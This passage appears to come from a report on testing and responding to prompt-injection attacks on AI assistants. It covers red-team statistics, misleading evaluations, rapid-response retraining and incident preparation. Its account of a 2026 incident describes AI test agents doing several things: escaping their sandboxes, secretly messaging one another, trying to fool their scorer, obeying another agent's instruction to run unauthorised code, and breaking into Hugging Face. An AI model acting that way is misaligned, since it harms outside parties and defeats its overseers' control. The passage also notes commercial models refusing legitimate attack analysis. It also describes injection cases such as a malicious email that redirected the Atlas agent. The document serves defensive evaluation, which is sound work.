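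Only a formal proof can give an upper bound, because it covers every attack in A, including those nobody has invented. The bound holds only if the proof's assumptions do. The proof for FIDES, for example, requires correct labels on the data. Testers should therefore attack the assumptions. In the protocol that Narisetty and colleagues propose, testers forge the origin of data, trick people into approving harmful actions, and look for information that leaks through the system's behaviour. If a strong attacker's success rate still stayed near zero, that would be good evidence that defences of this kind improve on filters and training.

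### How much 500 failures prove

Suppose a red team sends the assistant 500 malicious emails and none works. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the attacks' success rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 further emails would work is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.8%. An upper bound is pessimistic, but the chance is still 55% using the best estimate of the rate, 2/(5n), which is 0.08% for n = 500 failed emails. To show with 95% confidence that 1,000 emails have less than a 1% chance of producing a success, the team would need about 300,000 failures in a row.

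This bound applies only if the thief's emails are no better than the red team's. The red team's failures, however many, cannot be used to estimate how often a more skilled attacker would succeed. The attempts also may not be independent. If the 500 emails are variations on ten ideas, they are closer to ten trials, and the bound rises to 26%.

The contest run by Nasr and colleagues shows that a low success rate per attempt can be misleading. In one version of the challenge, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with the repeated-request defence. A tester who made 500 attempts at that rate would have a 37% chance of seeing no successes. Yet the researchers report that participants eventually beat every challenge.

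The success rate per attempt is also unreliable for comparing defences. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with the marking defence and 28.8% without it. Participants varied widely in skill, and anyone who had found a working text had reason to keep submitting shorter versions because the contest rewarded brevity, so the higher rate probably doesn't mean that the defence helped attackers. The share of attack goals that at least one participant reached is harder to distort in this way, but it depends heavily on how many people tried and for how long.

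### The objection to all-powerful testers

A tester with unlimited time, knowledge and computing power will break almost any defence, and might persuade a firm to reject one that would have stopped every attacker the firm was likely to face. Apruzzese and colleagues see the purpose of security as raising the attacker's costs. They accept that researchers may study attackers with perfect knowledge, but think it unfair to reject a paper only because its attacker knows less. Nasr and colleagues are stricter. They assume the attacker has plenty of computing power because they want to know whether anyone can break a defence, not how hard it is, and they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could beat it in a day.

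The earlier example of the thief who attacks 2,000 companies supports the objection. Her expected income was $200,000 and her costs were $150,000. A filter that added $60,000 to her costs would make the attack unprofitable, even if a tester with more money could still get past it.

Real systems also tend to give attackers less help than contests do. Participants in the 2025 contest could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, whereas a spammer on Facebook typically can't tell which layer of protection blocked a post. Defenders can also respond to attacks. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos bet that his company would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale. This is less comforting for the firm, because a thief who writes to one employee gives defenders much less to notice.

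A reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues replied that it is reasonable to assume an attacker can only send inputs and see the results, but unreasonable to rely on her not knowing how the defence works. They accepted this distinction. The 2025 tests show that such ignorance may offer little protection. Against one of the secret checks, the search method reached 76% of its goals when it had no information that the check existed, and 95% when it had the details.

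Limiting how often an attacker can query the firm's own assistant may not help much either. Zhang and colleagues developed web pages against one model, then used them on two others with the same defences, and the pages still succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average. The thief in the firm's threat model can practise on her own subscription, where the firm can neither see nor block her attempts.

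Some of the successful attacks needed only modest resources. A small, freely available model produced the web-page attacks, with ten tries per page. In the 2025 tests, the search method typically needed 13 to 110 queries for each goal it reached, depending on the model and the defence.

An attack that uses few queries can still take a lot of work. In the phishing contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, four teams had perfect scores, but the winners used 320 queries and the fourth-placed team used 9,982. The winners were two people who relied on expert knowledge of web pages and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, though they may have spent part of that time waiting to see how others did. The fourth-placed team probably automated most of its work. The third-placed entrant, working alone, used 608 queries and needed only 12 days. The query counts from the 2025 tests also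 leave out the work of building the search program, although an attacker who already has such a program can reuse it with little effort.

The objection is therefore a good reason to measure the resources an attack takes, but not to use a weaker tester. A strong tester can record what an attacker would have achieved after an hour, a day or a week, while a test that stops after a day can't show what would have happened later.

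### Reporting success against effort

The firm could ask its testers for results like these, for 20 different attack goals:

| What the tester does | What the tester knows | Total effort | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays published attacks | Nothing about the firm | 1 hour | 0 of 20 |
| Practises on a purchased copy | Which assistant the firm uses | 3 days | 3 of 20 |
| Designs attacks on the firm's defences | The filter and the assistant's permissions | 3 weeks | 9 of 20 |
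| Adds an automated search | The same | 3 weeks and $10,000 of computing | 14 of 20 |

The second row should worry the firm more than the first, which the salesman would probably quote. If three days of a specialist's time cost $3,000 and a stolen mailbox is worth $5,000 to a thief, one success would more than pay for the attack.

Suppose a better defence meant that the first successful attack took three weeks and $30,000. A thief interested only in this firm's mailbox would give up. But a thief who could reuse the attack would need mailboxes from only six of the 2,000 companies that use the assistant (0.3%) to break even. Whether the defence is good enough could therefore depend on whether the attacker can reuse the attack.

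Testers should record their working days, expertise, computing costs and access as well as their queries. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest measuring the time needed to write the attacker's code, although they admit this is an imperfect measure of human effort.

The 2025 tests give a partial example of such a report. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search method needed a median of 13 queries per success without a defence. The marking defence raised the median to only 14, while the most resistant filter raised it to 46. These medians exclude goals the search never reached, so they understate how much effort the filter added. But the filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%, and few firms would accept that loss to make attacks take more queries.

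Reports should therefore include the burden the defence places on its users. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defence, measures how many ordinary tasks an agent completes with and without an attack. Narisetty and colleagues would add the computing overhead and how many times the system asks a person for approval.

### Signs of a misleading evaluation

An evaluation that reports a low attack success rate should also report the rate for the same attacks without the defence. AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no added protection. Testing a useless filter on that model with that attack would therefore also give a success rate of zero.

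The definition of success can change the result just as much. When Zhang and colleagues tested the screenshot detector with the original pages and agents that see only screenshots, 77% of the relevant runs reached the attacker's page, but none interacted with it. When direct downloads, which don't require another page, are included, 24% of all runs ended in the harmful action. The detector's seller could therefore accurately report an attack success rate of 0%, while a competitor could report 77% from the same test.

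Automatic scoring can count failed attacks as successes and successful attacks as failures. During the 2025 tests, one attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing useful about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. A buyer should ask to see some examples, including attempts that the scorer counted as failures.

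A detector may also get a perfect score by blocking too much. Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their attack pages, and the attack success rate fell from about 90% to zero. But its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from about 1% to 39% for one type of agent and 77% for the other. The zero also seems to apply only to the original pages, since the starting success rates match those from before the pages were adapted. An attacker who studied the retrained detector might still get past it.

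The choice of tasks can also make a defence look perfect. If an assistant is designed to fix its plan before reading any email, and is tested only on requests to summarise emails, an attacker has almost no opportunity to change what it does. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing such designs on tasks where the next action depends on what the assistant reads. For the firm, this might mean asking the assistant to reply to customers who want to change an order.

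Who ran the test and what they stood to gain also matter. The salesman's colleagues have little reason to keep looking for weaknesses once they have a result they can advertise, while an outside tester who earns a bonus for every stolen mailbox has good reason to continue. If the salesman won't allow such a test, the firm should give his 99% very little weight.

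## Preparing to respond when the first real attacks arrive

Even if all 500 of a red team's emails fail, the true success rate could still be 0.6%. Suppose it is, and thieves start sending a total of 200 malicious emails a day to the 26 companies with the same assistant (like the firm's other figures, these are illustrative). On average, 1.2 emails succeed each day. If the assistant's maker repairs the weakness in one day instead of ten, the average number of successful emails falls from 12 to 1.2. If the thieves choose targets at random, the firm's own chance of losing its mailbox falls from about 37% to under 5%, even though the assistant was just as easy to fool when the attack began.

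That calculation starts when somebody notices the attack. If people notice only one theft in five, the first one they notice will be the fifth on average, after about four days. The total is then 17 thefts with the slow repair and about six with the fast one. With a one-day repair, most of the thefts happen before anybody notices the attack, and raising the share noticed to one in two would cut the total from about six to about three.

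The firm can also stop its own losses before the repair arrives by switching the assistant off. Each day the assistant runs during this attack, the firm has a 4.5% chance of a theft, for an expected loss of about $90,000. If a day without the assistant costs $5,000 in lost work, switching it off is worthwhile whenever an alert has more than about a 1 in 18 chance of being real. But an employee who has to reach the finance director for permission on a Saturday will probably leave it running.

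### What to build beforehand

Besides better logs, the firm needs someone who receives alerts at night and at weekends and has written authority to act on them. Separate switches for the assistant's functions also help, because the employee on call can then stop messages to strangers without turning off the summaries that staff rely on.

The firm also needs to know whom to call at the maker for a repair, and how to install an urgent update without waiting for the usual monthly schedule. To test these preparations, the head of security could stage a theft without warning and time how long it takes someone to notice, switch off the right function and install a dummy update.

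Finally, the 26 companies and the maker could agree in advance to pass on any captured malicious email within a day, after removing confidential material. If their lawyers start negotiating this during an attack, the negotiation could easily take longer than the repair.

### Learning from one example

A fast repair is of little use if it stops only the exact attack that was captured. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defence could learn from very few jailbreaks. They took six known strategies, such as writing a harmful request in a cipher or presenting it as part of a programming exercise, and gave the defence one or more successful examples of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy, in the same style but with different harmful aims. The defence learned from these imitations and from ordinary requests.

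The researchers compared five ways of using this material to protect three chatbots. Retraining the guard, a smaller model that screens each request before the chatbot sees it, worked best. After seeing one example of each strategy, the retrained guard cut the share of attacks that succeeded by a factor of more than 240. It cut the share by a factor of more than 15 for variants it had not seen, such as Morse code where the examples had used a simpler cipher. The number of ordinary requests it refused rose only slightly. Automatically written text-matching rules also did well against the original strategies, but lost much more of their advantage against the variants.

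If a repair to the email assistant worked equally well, a 240-fold reduction would cut thefts from 1.2 a day to one every 200 days. A 15-fold reduction would still leave one every 12 or 13 days, so the firm would need to keep its other defences.

The method may be less effective in practice. Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves and did not run an adaptive test against the updated guard. They also assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards. That is plausible when a chatbot's answer contains instructions for a weapon, but a message carrying a stolen contract out of the firm may look like any other. Because the developer responds only after the user has received the answer, the method is better suited to misuse that takes many successful attempts than to misuse where one answer is enough.

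The models in this experiment are now old, but companies use the same idea on current products. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google protects Gemini in programs such as Gmail and Docs. Google collects new attacks from its human testers, automated attack programs, outside researchers who claim bounties, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already know it and assign someone to deal with it. Another program then generates variants of the attack, and Google retrains its defences on some variants and tests them on others.

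Retraining takes time, so Google first changes settings. It can require the user to confirm an action, remove suspicious web addresses or stop the assistant from using one tool straight after another. A firm that already has such controls can respond faster. For example, it might normally skip approval for low-risk messages but require it for everything once an attack begins.

Google simulates attacks with and without each defence, but Gavish reports no success rates. The one relevant figure, a 75% boost to synthetic data generation, does not measure how many attacks succeed.

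### Finding the attack before outsiders do

OpenAI runs a similar process for Atlas, its web browser with an AI agent that can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model practises on a simulator, where it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders.

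In one case, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks found in this way and gave it to all Atlas users by 22 December 2025. Some of the attack strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

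That is good evidence that a developer can find some attacks before outsiders do, but OpenAI also gives no success rates, and outsiders sometimes find attacks first. When Atlas came out in October, OpenAI said it had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns, but Fortune (2025) reported at the time that people on social media were already sharing successful prompt injections.

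A firm that buys an assistant can't retrain it, but it can ask how long the maker took to ship an update for each of the last few reported flaws, and whether customers had to install the updates themselves. The firm could estimate repair time better from the answers than from a promise of rapid response.

### Giving defenders a head start

When a new AI model is good at cyberattacks, its developer can give it to defenders first. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws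 before attackers had a model of similar ability. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

One of the early flaws to be repaired was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic published further results on 22 May, again under the title *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its partners had together found over ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version using an earlier model.

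Open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, improved more slowly. By the same date, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Including less serious flaws, there were 97 patches for 1,596 reports, according to the Anthropic dashboard that Openwall (2026) quoted on its security mailing list.

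Those figures probably make the project look less effective than it was. Software maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the reports were recent. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing the fix. But Anthropic accepts that there was a shortage of people. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

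Checking the reports took work too. Anthropic and outside experts examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical and found that about 91% were real but only 62% deserved the rating. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws.

A head start helps only if defenders can find a flaw, check it, repair it and get users to install the repair before attackers catch up. Mythos Preview greatly shortened the first step, so the other steps became the bottleneck. More money for maintainers would probably have helped more than an even better model for finding flaws.

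Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join the project. This spreads the benefit but may add to the queue of reports. The firm with the email assistant would benefit only if it installed the resulting updates promptly, and it would still be exposed to prompt injection, which no ordinary patch removes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

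In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and had not told them to attack anyone outside the test. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. It had put the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they exploited flaws in shared software to reach the internet, then used exposed passwords and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems.

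METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, a motive that nobody could have predicted by considering only whether an attack would make money for a thief.

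OpenAI had foreseen that a model might try to reach places it shouldn't, so it restricted the agents' network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also notes that the industry had been forecasting attacks by autonomous agents. But OpenAI had not expected agents in separate sandboxes to cooperate, or to find unknown flaws in the service that supplied them with software.

OpenAI's technical report and a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe several chances to stop the agents earlier:

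- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the shared service had failed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it, blocked the routes they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July.
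- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face three days later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice warnings and to act on them. The failure to act seems more important. In June, OpenAI had an alert, an investigation and people on call, but no rule that required them to stop the test. The leaders of the July response also did not realise the message board's significance, so the knowledge from May and June was of little use to them.

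The repair of 5 July had the same weakness as a filter that blocks one captured email, because it closed only particular routes. The agents still had impossible tasks and a shared service, and they still tended to look for ways around obstacles. They found new routes in about a day.

### How the companies identified the attacker

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, using a language model to pick out important signals from its security data. The company published its account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. When OpenAI told Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. By comparing such details, the companies concluded on 20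 July that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role the next day.

By then a week had passed since the agents' last known break-in at Hugging Face. They had gone from one machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Either company would have found it harder to identify the attacker from its own records, which is a good reason to agree beforehand how to share findings.

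Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the attack. It wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need one.

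Restricting dangerous capabilities can therefore slow down defenders who lack special access. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer automatic refusals. This could help a company in Hugging Face's position, but only if it applies for access before the attack.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It had such monitors before, but not on the tests that led to the attack. Responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools that can stop every test of a given type at once, and separating its sandboxes more strictly from the internet and from one another.

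The 30-minute rule is probably the most useful of these changes because it makes stopping the default. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but an attack is easier to recognise once it has been studied, and in June an alert alone was not enough.

Some of the changes are to the models themselves. One agent doubted whether it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. This resembles indirect prompt injection, except that the instructions came from another AI agent. OpenAI says it is training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stop safely when a task is impossible.

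Almost everything public about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR did not examine the company's response, and its three investigators, one from the research group Redwood Research, spent only six days on site. They had to return twice, partly because the first sets of data were incomplete. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. A company could agree on these terms with an outside investigator before an incident happens.

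### Events that should change the defence

The firm with the email assistant can apply the same lesson by deciding in advance what each warning will lead it to do, and who may do it without asking:

- **Someone uses the false password planted in the mailbox.** The employee on call stops the assistant's outgoing messages and outside web requests, saves the logs, and switches off the whole assistant unless there is an innocent explanation within 30 minutes.
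- **The decoy mailbox receives instructions meant for an assistant.** The head of security tries the email on an isolated copy that day and sends it to the maker and the other 25 companies.
- **Another company with the same assistant reports a theft.** Staff approve every message to a stranger until the maker's repair has passed the firm's own tests, and the finance director releases the emergency budget.
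- **Researchers publish a working attack on a similar assistant.** The firm's testers try it, along with several variants, within two days. If any of them works, the firm closes the route the data took.
- **The maker gives the assistant a new tool or access to more data.** The firm leaves the addition switched off until testers have attacked it.
- **A model with much stronger hacking skills becomes widely available.** The firm installs all outstanding security updates within a week and repeats its automated tests with a stronger attacking model.
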